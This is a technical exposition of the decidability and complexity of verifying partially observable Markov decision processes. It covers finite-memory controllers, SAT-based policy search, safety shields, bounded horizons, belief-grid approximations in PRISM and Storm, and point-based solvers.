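A hidden coin flip selects a left or a right game, and the agent gets no observations. Each round consists of one or more "simulate" actions followed by "check". In the left game, every state is bad except one, which a round with n simulations reaches with probability 0.6ⁿ and which the run then never leaves. In the right game, every state is good except one, which a round with n simulations visits with probability 0.4ⁿ before the game continues. The agent must ensure that, with probability 1, the run visits bad states only finitely often.

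If all rounds have the same length, the run visits the bad state in the right game infinitely often. If the agent stops checking after some time, it may still be outside the refuge in the left game. The rounds must therefore grow at the right speed. If n is the length of a round, the probabilities 0.6ⁿ must have an infinite sum over all rounds, so that the run is certain to reach the refuge, and the probabilities 0.4ⁿ must have a finite sum, so that the run visits the bad state on the right only finitely often. Both conditions hold if the agent chooses the length of round i so that 0.6ⁿ is about 1/i, because 0.4ⁿ is then about 1/i^1.79. The tenth round has about five simulations, the hundredth nine and the thousandth fourteen. Chatterjee uses rounds that grow this way for an automaton with value 1 in which no word succeeds with probability 1.

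As in the proof of the gap theorem, we then replace each simulation with a word w for an automaton D whose threshold problem is undecidable, so D(w) replaces 0.6 and 1 − D(w) replaces 0.4. If some word has D(w) above 1/2, the agent can use it in rounds of growing length and satisfy the objective with probability 1. If no word does, each round is at least as likely to visit the bad state on the right as to reach the refuge on the left. If the run is certain to reach the refuge, the probabilities on the left sum to infinity, and so do those on the right. The run then visits the bad state infinitely often, so no policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. An algorithm for the almost-sure coBüchi question would therefore solve the threshold problem for D.

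The proof depends on rounds that grow without limit, which require a policy with infinite memory. For an agent with a finite-state controller, the answer is "no" for each of these models unless some word has D(w) = 1.

### What finite memory changes

Any physical controller has finite memory, so the question restricted to finite-memory controllers is arguably the practical one. Chatterjee and colleagues show that it is decidable for every parity objective. If some finite-state controller satisfies the objective with probability 1, then one with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory states does, where |S| is the number of states and d is the number of priorities. The same bound holds for satisfying the objective with positive probability.

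An example with six states shows that belief supports are not enough here. All six states look the same to the agent, and the run is equally likely to start in any of them. The agent has two actions, a and b.

| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z | X or Z |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′ | X′ or Z′ |

The coBüchi objective is to visit Y and Y′ only finitely often. Under either action, every state can follow some other state, so the support always contains all six states. A policy based on the support must therefore choose actions the same way at every step. It can always play a, always play b, or choose between them with fixed probabilities, and in each case the run keeps returning to Y and Y′.

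Alternating a and b works. If the run is in X when the agent is about to play a, it moves between X and X′ forever. If it is in Z when the agent is about to play b, it moves between Z and Z′ forever. Any other run passes through Y or Y′, and each time it has a 1/2 chance of entering one of these two cycles, so with probability 1 it eventually does. The agent needs only two memory states, although the general bound for this model, including its separate starting state, is 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion.

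The memory bound comes from merging the memory states of a controller that may be much larger. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* does this for the objective of a long-run average reward of 1, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each memory state gets a label that records four things:

- the belief support
- the model states from which the controller is certain to achieve the objective
- the model states to which the run is certain to keep returning
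- the actions the controller might take.

Memory states with the same label merge, and the merged state plays each of the recorded actions with equal probability. The proof shows that the new controller still achieves the objective. With |A| actions there are at most 2^(3|S|+|A|) labels, so the new controller has at most that many memory states.

Testing every controller up to such a bound would take doubly exponential time. Instead, Chatterjee and colleagues build a single exponentially large model whose observations include the belief support, and solve it in time polynomial in its size.

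These results apply only when the required probability is 1 and the required average reward is exactly 1. No algorithm can decide whether some finite-state controller makes the average reward exceed a given number below 1 with probability 1.

Some models avoid this difficulty. In a revealing POMDP, the agent repeatedly learns the true state, and *Revelations* and *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) use this to show that belief supports are sufficient for more objectives.

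### Searching for small policies

A policy may need exponential memory in the worst case, but for many models very little is enough. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, look for a policy with a given small number of memory states. This problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly but may take a long time to find one. SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true, are often good at such searches.

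For policies without memory, the formula has three kinds of variable, which represent the actions the policy may take after each observation, the states a run can then reach, and the states from which a path of at most k steps leads to the target. The formula requires the policy to allow at least one action after every observation, and every reachable state to have a path to the target of at most k steps. States with the same observation must have the same allowed actions. Controllers with memory need a few more variables for their memory updates.

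The researchers compared this method with an explicit algorithm that builds the belief-support model, with a 30-minute limit per run. In the Hallway problems, a robot sees only the walls around it and must reach a goal without entering a trap. In the Escape problems, it must avoid capture by a randomly moving agent that it can see only from adjacent cells. In RockSample, a rover must collect samples from good rocks and is destroyed if it samples a bad one.

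| Problem | States in the POMDP | Memory states in the policy | Explicit algorithm | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 | 3,573 | 2 | 128.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 | 39,273 | 2 | over 30 min | 1,157.1 s |
| Escape, 9 × 9 | 6,564 | 5 | 688.6 s | 60.2 s |
| Escape, 12 × 12 | 20,739 | 5 | over 30 min | 505.1 s |
| RockSample, 9 rocks | 25,173 | 2 | 197.3 s | 79.1 s |

The times exclude generating the formula, which the researchers say a better program could do quickly. The SAT solver ran out of time on the largest Hallway problem, which has 47,581 states. It also showed that no policy with one memory state works for the Hallway problems and that no policy with four works for Escape. Each of these negative results covers only one memory size, so it does not prove that no working policy exists.

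Junges and colleagues incrementally build a winning region, a set of supports from each of which some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters a bad state. In one of their examples, a robot in a maze sees only which directions are open, so three cells look alike. It has to go south in the middle cell and north in the outer two. If it knows that it is in one of the outer cells, a policy without memory still fails, because it would also have to go north in the middle cell. But once the solver has found a policy for the two corners further north, the robot can go north and then switch to that policy. The algorithm adds each policy it finds as a shortcut that later policies can use, so it can build complicated behaviour from simple parts.

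Any subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program needs to store only the largest ones. Junges and colleagues report that the method scales to POMDPs with billions of belief supports. Every support it identifies as winning is winning, but it can miss part of the largest possible winning region unless it searches policies with more memory, which is much slower.

### Shields

A shield uses the winning region to filter an agent's actions while the agent is running. It tracks the belief support and blocks every action that could lead to a support outside the region. The agent can choose freely among the remaining actions, for example to learn by trial and error how to collect more reward. It never enters a bad state, and it reaches the goal with probability 1 as long as it keeps trying all the allowed actions. Many learning agents do this because they choose partly at random. The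 shield requires the graph of possible transitions and observations, but no probabilities or rewards.

In variant C, the shield allows the car to watch and flash but blocks "drive" and "yield" until the pedestrian has made a gesture. A shield that only has to prevent failure also works for variant A, but there it only lets the car watch forever. If any observation could be wrong, even very rarely, a shield based on supports has to treat the less likely state as possible, so it can block nearly every useful action.

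In 2023, Carr, Jansen, Junges and Topcu combined shields with deep reinforcement learning and found that a well-integrated shield kept agents safe during learning and could also speed it up.

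## What does a bounded horizon buy, and at what cost?

If every run of a POMDP ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, an algorithm can answer any reachability, safety or reward question about it exactly. A deterministic policy for k steps is a tree, with one action at the start, one for each possible first observation, and so on. There are finitely many such trees, so an algorithm can evaluate them all and find the highest success probability that any policy can achieve within k steps. It can therefore establish both "yes" and "no" answers, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP when runs have no limit.

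With three actions and two observations, a tree for four steps contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 actions, so there are 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 trees. An algorithm can avoid listing them by choosing the best action separately after each history. It follows one history to the end, goes back a step, tries the next action or observation, and passes the best result up the tree. It examines 6⁴ = 1,296 histories for four steps, but about 4 · 10¹⁵ for twenty. It needs little memory because it stores only the current history and the best results found along it.

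Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the threshold problem for a bounded horizon is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem solvable with polynomial memory, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The theorem applies when the horizon is written in unary, so that a horizon of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols of input. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that, as far as they are aware, the complexity is unknown when the horizon is written in digits.

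### A game against coin flips

The hardness proof translates logical formulas into POMDPs. An example is "there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. This statement is false because the two clauses together require y to differ from x, but y can equal x whichever value x has. Deciding whether such statements are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

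The POMDP first picks a clause at random and hides the choice from the agent. It then goes through the variables in order. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable, and a coin flip that the agent sees sets each "for every" variable. The run succeeds if the hidden clause is true. The model stays small because the state records only the hidden clause, the current variable and whether the clause is already true.

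The agent does not know which clause the model picked, so it is sure to succeed only if it makes every clause true however the coins land. The best success probability is therefore 1 if the statement is true and less than 1 if it is false. In the example, the coin makes y equal to x with probability 1/2, and the hidden clause is then the false one with probability 1/2, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.75 at best. If y comes first, the agent sees it, chooses the opposite value for x and always succeeds.

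An agent that could see the clause would need to satisfy only that one. The difficulty depends on what the agent observes, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed:

| What the agent observes | Threshold problem with a bounded horizon | Reachability threshold without a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Something in between | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

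A blind agent's plan is a list of k actions, which an algorithm can check quickly. If the agent receives observations, its plan is a tree that may be exponentially large in k.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, even with unlimited computation before the run, there are most likely models in which a controller with polynomial memory and polynomial time per step cannot act optimally.

Brice and colleagues proved that the bounded problem remains PSPACE-complete when an adversary chooses the starting state from a list. The agent may then have to act at random. If the car in the crossing example has one step and an adversary chooses the pedestrian's intention, always yielding can fail with certainty, while tossing a coin between "yield" and "drive" succeeds with probability 1/2. With n possible starting states, a random choice among n deterministic policies is enough. Brice and colleagues'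 practical algorithm was much faster on standard benchmarks than the only earlier tool for such models.

### Rough answers and compact models

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that even rough estimates are hard to calculate. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could always calculate a value between 1% and 100% of the best total reward for POMDPs with non-negative rewards and a horizon equal to the number of states. Then every problem in PSPACE would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The translation above does not prove this, because it can give a false statement a success probability very close to 1.

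Like Condon and Lipton's gap theorem, this proof relies on interactive proofs. A theorem by Adi Shamir turns any PSPACE problem into a formula game against coin flips that the player can win either almost always or almost never. The agent plays the game, then goes through the formula clause by clause, restating the values of the variables. The POMDP would need exponentially many states to store all the values, so it picks one variable and one value in advance, and the round counts only if the variable takes that value. If the agent later misstates this variable, it loses all future rewards. The agent does not know which variable the POMDP tracks, so over enough rounds it gains too little from cheating to matter.

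The same construction works for success probabilities. Let the POMDP secretly pick one round and count the run as a success only if that round earns a reward. The best success probability is then close to 1/2 if the agent can win the game and close to 0 if it cannot. Estimating this probability to within 0.2 is therefore as hard as solving the original problem.

Lusena and colleagues cite one exception, a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, who showed how to approximate the best probability of reaching a goal when only a fixed number of states share each observation.

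All these results assume that the model lists every state. Engineers often describe a system by variables instead, and thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, notes that for bounded horizons such descriptions generally raise the complexity exponentially, for example from polynomial to exponential time. For very compact descriptions, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, state that the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time, without relying on an unproved assumption about PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues proved a similar result for approximation, which applies even if the agent sees the whole state.

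Limiting the search to policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier. In *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, Mundhenk showed that finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

### Exact value iteration

Exact value iteration, which Smallwood and Sondik developed for POMDPs, finds the best plan for every starting belief at once. For each plan, it computes the probability of success from each starting state. The plan's success probability from a belief b is the average of these probabilities, weighted by b. Each plan's success probability is therefore a linear function of the belief, and the best achievable value is the maximum of these functions.

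The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. If it has n plans for the remaining steps, a plan that is one step longer consists of a first action and one of the n plans for each observation, so there are |A| · n^|O| longer plans. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14,348,907 for four and about 6 · 10¹⁴ for five.

Many of these plans are never strictly best at any belief, so the algorithm can discard them before the next step. In variant A of the crossing example, we can write a plan as a pair of success probabilities, the first for a pedestrian who means to cross and the second for one who means to wait. With one step left, "yield" is (1, 0), "drive" is (0, 1), and "watch" is (0, 0), so the algorithm can discard "watch". With two steps left, we can also watch once and then follow the signal, which gives (0.85, 0.85).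 Discarding the useless plans at each step keeps the calculation small.

| Steps | All plans | Plans needed | Best success probability from belief 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 5 | 0.939 |

Fijalkow and colleagues point out that in other models the value can have exponentially many linear pieces, so discarding useless plans is not enough. With discounting, the same algorithm can also approximate the value of an infinite run.

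Watching is free in variant A, so the best plan for k steps is to watch k − 1 times and then follow the majority of the signals. With four steps, the majority of three signals is right with probability

0.85³ + 3 · 0.85² · 0.15 = 0.939.

With six steps, the car can follow the majority of five signals and succeed with probability 0.973. Three steps give no higher probability of success than two, because a second signal can only confirm the first or produce a tie.

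### What the answer says about longer runs

The best probability of reaching the target within k steps is a lower bound on the reachability value, because a run that reaches the target by then counts as a success whatever happens later. The six-step calculation for variant A proves that the reachability value is at least 0.973, and the true value is 1.

The highest probability of avoiding a bad state for k steps is an upper bound on the safety value, because a run that stays safe forever also stays safe for k steps. For example, the possibly cracked machine from the earlier sections survives ten steps with probability 0.5005, slightly above its safety value of 0.5.

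Neither calculation gives an upper bound on the probability of success when more steps are allowed. Suppose an attacker again controls the car in variant A and does the opposite of what the signals suggest, while a regulation requires the probability of failure to stay below 0.9. With a horizon of two steps, no attack succeeds with probability above 0.85, so the car passes the check. With four steps, the best attack succeeds with probability 0.939, which exceeds the limit, so the first result holds only for attacks that take at most two steps.

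A policy that is optimal for a bounded horizon can also lead to certain failure afterwards. The robot described earlier can either risk a repair, which destroys it with probability 0.01, or skip the repair and certainly fail at step 1,000. For a horizon of 999 steps, skipping the repair is optimal and safe. For 1,000 steps, the best policy is to repair, and the probability of staying safe is 0.99.

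A designer can avoid this by requiring the plan to end in a belief from which some policy is certain or nearly certain to stay safe, as in the algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues.

### No computable horizon is long enough

For every POMDP and every margin of error, the bounded reachability value comes within that margin of the true value once the horizon is long enough. No algorithm can compute a long enough horizon for every model and margin. If one could, an algorithm could also compute the bounded value exactly at that horizon and so approximate the true value for every POMDP, which the gap theorem rules out.

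Even a much weaker guarantee is impossible. For any computable rule h that sets a horizon from the model, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a model with n states, or a rule that inspects every transition probability, there is a blind POMDP whose reachability value is above 0.99 but whose best success probability within h steps is at most 0.01. Otherwise, one could decide whether a two-counter machine halts by calculating the bounded value for the corresponding POMDP. The result would be above 0.01 if the machine halted and below 0.01, at any horizon, if it did not.

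So if a verifier checks a model for a million steps and finds a success probability near zero, the length of the check alone does not show that the value is small. The verifier also needs information from the model, as in variant B, where long plans are provably useless because watching is penalized.

For safety, an algorithm can compute a sufficient horizon. The proof that the safety value can be approximated gives a computable rate β at which runs that are neither failed nor near-safe are guaranteed to disappear. After enough steps, the upper bound is therefore close to the true value. For the cracked machine, this argument guarantees an error of at most 0.2 only after about 2 · 10²⁵ steps, although two steps are enough.

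### Using a bounded guarantee

A bounded horizon is harmless when the task itself ends, as a single flight or crossing does. The guarantee then covers the whole task, but it applies to one task at a time. If a vehicle completes each trip safely with probability 0.999 and the trips are independent, the probability that it completes 1,000 trips without a failure is about 0.368.

Rintanen doubts that many systems have a natural limit on the horizon, and argues that autonomous robots and Internet agents typically have no reasonable upper bound. He suggests that earlier work used bounded horizons and discounting mainly because the algorithms are simpler. His alternative, the long-run average reward, makes the threshold problem for POMDPs undecidable again.

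A common compromise is to plan a few steps ahead, take one action, and plan again from the new belief. In variant A, a car that always plans four steps ahead watches until one intention leads by three signals. With that lead, it acts because three contrary signals would only restore a tie, so watching longer gains nothing within its horizon. The car succeeds with probability 0.995, although its first four-step plan had a success probability of only 0.939.

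The robot with the optional repair fares worse. If it plans 100 steps ahead, it detects no danger, skips the repair and is certain to fail at step 1,000. Both agents replan in the same way, so the bounded calculation does not determine how well replanning works. To guarantee how the resulting policy behaves, a verifier has to analyse it over the whole run.

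## How far can a continuum of beliefs be made finite?

The belief MDP is fully observable, so ordinary MDP algorithms can solve any POMDP that has only finitely many reachable beliefs. When there are infinitely many, a program has to work with a finite model. It can round each belief to a few fixed ones, or explore the beliefs reachable from the initial belief and stop at some point. The value of the finite model is a sound bound on the POMDP's true value if all the simplifications err in the same direction.

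### Rounding beliefs to a grid

The reachability value is the supremum of linear functions of the belief, one for each plan. It is therefore convex, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. William Lovejoy used this property in 1991 to compute upper bounds on the value. His method fixes a finite grid of beliefs and replaces the value at any other belief with an average of the values at nearby grid points.

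Suppose the car in the crossing example has belief 0.85 in "cross", and the grid contains only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. Since 0.85 = 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5, the grid model moves the car to belief 1 with probability 0.7 and to belief 0.5 with probability 0.3. This is like giving the car a hint that makes it certain of "cross" 70% of the time. A hint cannot lower the best probability of success, so the grid model's value is at least the true value.

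In variant B, where each watch ends the run in failure with probability 0.05, one watch from belief 0.5 leads to 0.85 or 0.15. By symmetry both have the same value, so the bound U at belief 0.5 satisfies

U = 0.95 · (0.7 + 0.3 U),

which gives U = 0.930. The true value is 0.847.

Adding the beliefs 0.15 and 0.85 to the grid removes the error in this first step. Let u be the bound at belief 0.85. If the car watches again, the next signal agrees with the first with probability 0.745 and raises the belief to 0.970, which the grid model splits between 0.85 and 1 with weights 0.201 and 0.799. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5, where the bound is 0.95u. So

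u = 0.95 · (0.745 · (0.799 + 0.201u) + 0.255 · 0.95u),

which gives u = 0.901 and a bound of 0.856 at belief 0.5.

| Grid | Upper bound for variant B |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.930 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.897 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 1 | 0.856 |
| 0, 0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 0.970, 1 | 0.847 |

The last grid gives the exact value because acting at belief 0.970 is better than watching any further, so the best policy never leaves the grid. The two five-point grids differ only in where their points lie, and the one that matches the reachable beliefs is much better.

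The number of points in an evenly spaced grid grows quickly with the number of states that share an observation. If 14 states share one, a grid with steps of 1/4 has 2,380 points for that observation, and a grid with steps of 1/12 has 5,200,300.

### Stopping the exploration

The other approach is to explore the actual beliefs and assign an estimate to each belief where the exploration stops. For an upper bound, the estimate can be the highest success probability of an agent that sees the state from then on. An ordinary MDP calculation gives this probability for each state, and averaging these probabilities, weighted by the belief, gives the estimate. For a lower bound, the estimate can be the success probability of any fixed policy from that belief, for example one that ignores the past.

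In variant B, a car that can observe the pedestrian's intention succeeds with probability 1, so the upper estimate is 1 at every belief. The lower estimate can come from acting immediately on the more likely intention. A program that detects repeated beliefs then computes the following bounds.

| Explored beliefs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.950 |
| 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
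| 0.030, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 0.970 | 0.847 | 0.847 |

Another classical estimate, the fast informed bound, is the value that an agent would have if it learned the previous state after every step. For variant B this value is 0.950, because watching once would reveal the intention permanently.

Stopping works badly when the beliefs converge to a limit without reaching it, or when a policy that sees the state would do far better than any policy that doesn't. Rounding merges these nearly equal beliefs, but it gives the policy extra information about the state.

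For lower bounds, interpolation doesn't work, because a convex function lies below the lines between its points and an average of neighbouring values may therefore be too high. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, use a different operation, which they call belief clipping. It removes some probability from a belief b so that what remains, rescaled to add up to 1, is a chosen belief c. If the removed probability is Δ, then

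V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(c) + (the worst possible outcome for the removed part).

Suppose the agent at b follows the best policy for c. With probability 1 − Δ, the process behaves exactly as it would from c. Otherwise, the result is no worse than the worst outcome under any policy, which can be taken as 0 for success probabilities. Clipping the belief 0.85 to certainty removes 0.15 of the probability and gives a lower bound of 0.85, while clipping it to 0.5 keeps only 0.3 and gives 0.3 · V(0.5). For a given c, Δ is smallest when we keep the largest multiple of c that fits under b, so 1 − Δ is the minimum of b(s)/c(s) over the states where c(s) > 0. Bork and colleagues use an optimisation program to choose the best c from a finite list.

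### How PRISM and Storm use these methods

The model checker PRISM starts from a grid of beliefs. In *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, Norman, Parker and Zou (2015) solve the grid model to get a bound over all policies, build a policy from the solution, and analyse that policy to get the opposite bound. If the gap is too wide, they refine the grid and repeat. The journal version is *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017).

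A rough grid can be enough to find a very good policy. With the three-point grid for variant B, if the car chooses each action by looking one step ahead and using the interpolated values, it watches until one intention leads by two signals, which is the optimal rule. The lower bound of 0.847 is exact, and the upper bound of 0.930 is too high.

Norman and colleagues also handle systems with clocks. They require the clocks to be visible to the controller and convert them to whole numbers, which yields a finite POMDP. In one of their small examples, a controller that could see the outcome of a random choice would use it to pick a delay of 0 or 1 time units and always reach its target. Because the outcome is hidden, the controller succeeds with probability at most 0.5. They applied the method to a security protocol meant to stop either party from denying that it took part, a task scheduler, and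 a device that prevents covert communication. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes the grid method as a way to synthesise strategies as well as check properties.

Storm combines both approaches, using the method from *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020). It explores outwards from the starting belief, rounds each new belief to grid points as it appears, and stops where further exploration seems unlikely to matter, so it never creates grid points that no run can reach. It solves the resulting MDP, then repeats the process with a finer grid for the observations where the rounding is coarsest. It also reopens beliefs that a nearly optimal policy would visit and where the upper and lower estimates are still far apart. Storm also implements the 2022 method for lower bounds, which explores exact beliefs up to a size limit and then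 uses the value of a simple policy where it stops, optionally with clipping.

### How close the bounds come

Bork and colleagues tested the 2020 method on ten models with infinitely many reachable beliefs. In Drone, an aircraft must reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle that it sees only from nearby. In Refuel, a vehicle that cannot observe its position must reach a target before its energy runs out, and it can recharge at stations on the way. In Rocks, a robot must collect certain rocks but is unsure which ones, and both sensing and collecting incur penalties. The remaining models are small grids and mazes.

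The table gives the best bounds for each model in that paper. The last column shows how long Storm took to compute the bound over all policies. Entries of "60 s" and "30 min" are time limits for the refinement loop. Some of the longer runs ended early because memory ran out.

| Model | States | Value if the state were visible | Best policy value | Bound over all policies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
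| *Highest probability of success* | | | | | |
| Drone, 384 observations | 1,226 | 0.98 | at least 0.84 | at most 0.96 | 7 s |
| Drone, 761 observations | 1,226 | 0.98 | at least 0.96 | at most 0.97 | 60 s |
| Grid with obstacles | 17 | 1 | at least 0.93 | at most 0.94 | 60 s |
| Refuel, smaller | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 60 s |
| Refuel, larger | 470 | 0.99 | at least 0.45 | at most 0.58 | 30 min |
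| *Lowest expected cost* | | | | | |
| Grid, slip probability 0.1 | 17 | 3.56 | at most 4.70 | at least 4.61 | 30 min |
| Grid, slip probability 0.3 | 17 | 4.57 | at most 6.31 | at least 6.18 | 4 min |
| Maze | 15 | 5.64 | at most 6.32 | at least 6.32 | under 1 s |
| Rocks, smaller | 6,553 | 16.5 | 20 | 20 | 60 s |
| Rocks, larger | about 10,000 | 22 | at most 44 | at least 26 | 36 s |

The bounds agree to the digits shown in three of the ten models, and the gap is at most 2% in three more. In the smaller Refuel and Rocks models, the refinement loop ended with a finite model that describes the optimal policy exactly, with no hints left in the part that matters for that policy.

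Hidden states also make a large difference in Refuel. An ordinary MDP analysis of the smaller model gives a success probability of 0.98, but no policy that relies only on sensor readings exceeds 0.67. If the vehicle were an attacker, the MDP analysis would overstate the danger.

The number of states is a poor guide to the difficulty. For the 17-state grid with obstacles, refining the steps from 1/4 to 1/12 raised the number of beliefs in Storm's model from about 2,000 to about 2 million and lowered the bound from 1 to 0.94. The Crypt model has about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs. Storm explored them all and found the exact value, 0.2, in 8 seconds. With a grid of steps 1/12, it took 155 seconds and about 2 million beliefs to show only that the value is at most 0.84. When only finitely many beliefs are reachable, rounding can increase the number to explore, because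 a split belief may lead to grid points that the real process never visits.

PRISM was far slower on most of these models. For the grid with obstacles, it returned an interval from 0.21 to 1. On the maze, its lower and upper bounds met in 5 seconds.

In 2022, Bork and colleagues ran the grid method with more memory and steps of 1/8, which lowered the upper bound for the larger Refuel model to 0.51 and for the first Drone model to 0.94. Their new lower bounds came mostly from stopping the exploration and using a simple policy. On the smaller Refuel model, Storm found the lower bound 0.67 in under a second, and PRISM took 77 minutes to match it. Bork and colleagues report that most of the bounds were less than 10% off.

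One exception was a network model with 4,589 states, where the true minimum expected cost is 3.2 but every setting of the new method gave an upper bound of 6.56. On a variant with 200,000 states, where the aim is to maximise a reward, Storm found a lower bound of 769 in 290 seconds without clipping but needed 6,640 seconds to find the same bound with it. Clipping helped on the Rocks models, where it lowered the upper bound on cost from 38 to 20 in one case and from 44 to 26 in another, and both new bounds equal the true minimum. Bork and colleagues nevertheless conclude that in general clipping does not improve on stopping alone.

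Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested each tool on a different benchmark because they thought a direct comparison of such different methods would be misleading. PRISM's bounds on a 4 × 4 grid model generally tightened as the resolution of its belief grid increased, but a resolution of 3 gave unusually tight bounds for such a coarse grid, probably because its points happened to lie near the beliefs that mattered. Above a resolution of 11, PRISM needed more than an hour or more than 32 GB of memory. On a larger Refuel model, Storm's upper-bound method ran out of memory above a resolution of 5.

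Newer experiments have not removed the difficulty, as Storm's results in the 2026 tests by Chakraborty and colleagues on grids with holes showed.

"Sound" here applies to the model as written. Bork and colleagues had to change two older benchmarks, Crypt and Maze, because of mistakes in the original models. The numerical methods for the finite MDP also have a tolerance, set in the experiments to a relative precision of one in a million.

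### Bounds that never meet

No method of refinement can close the gap on every POMDP, because such a method would approximate every reachability value, which no algorithm can do. The small machine that amplifies an advantage in the proof of the gap theorem shows how an evenly spaced grid fails.

The first "check" sends the run left or right, and a second "check" wins from the left and loses from the right. With x = 1/2, each "simulate" returns the run to the start with probability 1/2 from either side, and no policy wins with probability above 1/2. Suppose also that the agent can see when the run has ended, though this does not help it.

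After a few simulations, the belief might be 0.94 for the start and 0.03 for each side. On a grid with steps of 0.1, this is a mixture of three points:

- certainty of the start, with weight 0.4
- 0.9 for the start and 0.1 for left, with weight 0.3
- 0.9 for the start and 0.1 for right, with weight 0.3.

In the grid model, the agent moves to one of these points and knows which one. If the right side is excluded, it can check without risk, and the run either wins or begins a new round. If the left side is excluded, it simulates until the run is certain to be back at the start. The agent never loses, and each round gives it another chance to win, so the grid model's value is 1. With steps of 0.001, the agent must simulate longer before the same thing happens, but the value is still 1.

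Exploring exact beliefs and stopping at any depth also gives 1. An agent that sees the state always wins in the end, because it can choose to check only when the run is on the left. The agent in the finite model can simulate until it reaches a belief where the exploration stopped.

A finer grid makes each hint in the grid model smaller, but under undiscounted reachability the agent can collect any number of hints without reducing its probability of success. In variant B, each attempt to collect a hint removes 5% of that probability, so finer grids help.

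Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) combine exploration with an operation similar to clipping, and prove that their algorithm's bounds meet for one class of models, described in a later section.

### Solvers for discounted rewards

Artificial intelligence researchers developed their most successful POMDP solvers mainly for discounted rewards. Exact value iteration keeps every plan that is best at some belief. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published in 2003, chooses a finite set of beliefs and keeps only the best plan at each. An agent could carry out any of these plans, so their values are lower bounds on the optimal value.

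The error depends on how densely the chosen beliefs cover the reachable ones. Suppose every reachable belief is within distance δ of a chosen one, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all states, and the rewards per step lie in a range of width 1. The values of two plans can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) in any state, so replacing the best plan at a belief with the best plan at its neighbour loses at most δ/(1 − γ). This loss can occur at every step, and discounting the losses gives a total of at most

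δ/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.95 the error bound is 400δ, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires chosen beliefs within 0.00025 of every reachable one. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 10,000δ. These are worst cases, and the bound gives no guarantee when γ = 1.

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons (2004), maintains both a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The lower bound again comes from plans, and the upper bound interpolates between beliefs that the solver has already evaluated, like a grid that grows where needed. The solver repeatedly goes down from the starting belief, taking the action with the best upper bound and following an observation that still contributes much uncertainty, and improves both bounds on the way back. The depth at which it can stop is computable in advance. If the gap between the bounds is at most 1 everywhere and γ = 0.95,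 everything after 90 steps contributes less than 0.01 to the gap at the start. That gap is therefore guaranteed to become as small as the user wants. SARSOP, published in 2008 by Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee, follows the same scheme but concentrates on beliefs that near-optimal policies reach.

These guarantees apply to the discounted value. In variant A of the crossing example, watching is free. If success earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, each watch multiplies the eventual reward by 0.95, so the discounted problem is the same as variant B. HSVI's two bounds would then meet at 0.847, although the car can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. With γ = 0.99, they would meet at 0.953.

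This matters little to a designer, since a model checker can still evaluate the solver's policy without discounting. But if success means that an attacker causes a disaster, 0.847 is not an upper bound on the risk, although it looks like one. Bork and colleagues raised this objection to discounting in safety analysis in a 2020 paper.

Setting γ to 1 does not solve this problem. PBVI's plans and the lower half of HSVI still give sound lower bounds, but PBVI's error formula divides by zero, and HSVI no longer has a depth beyond which future rewards are negligible.

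### Why expected cost is easier

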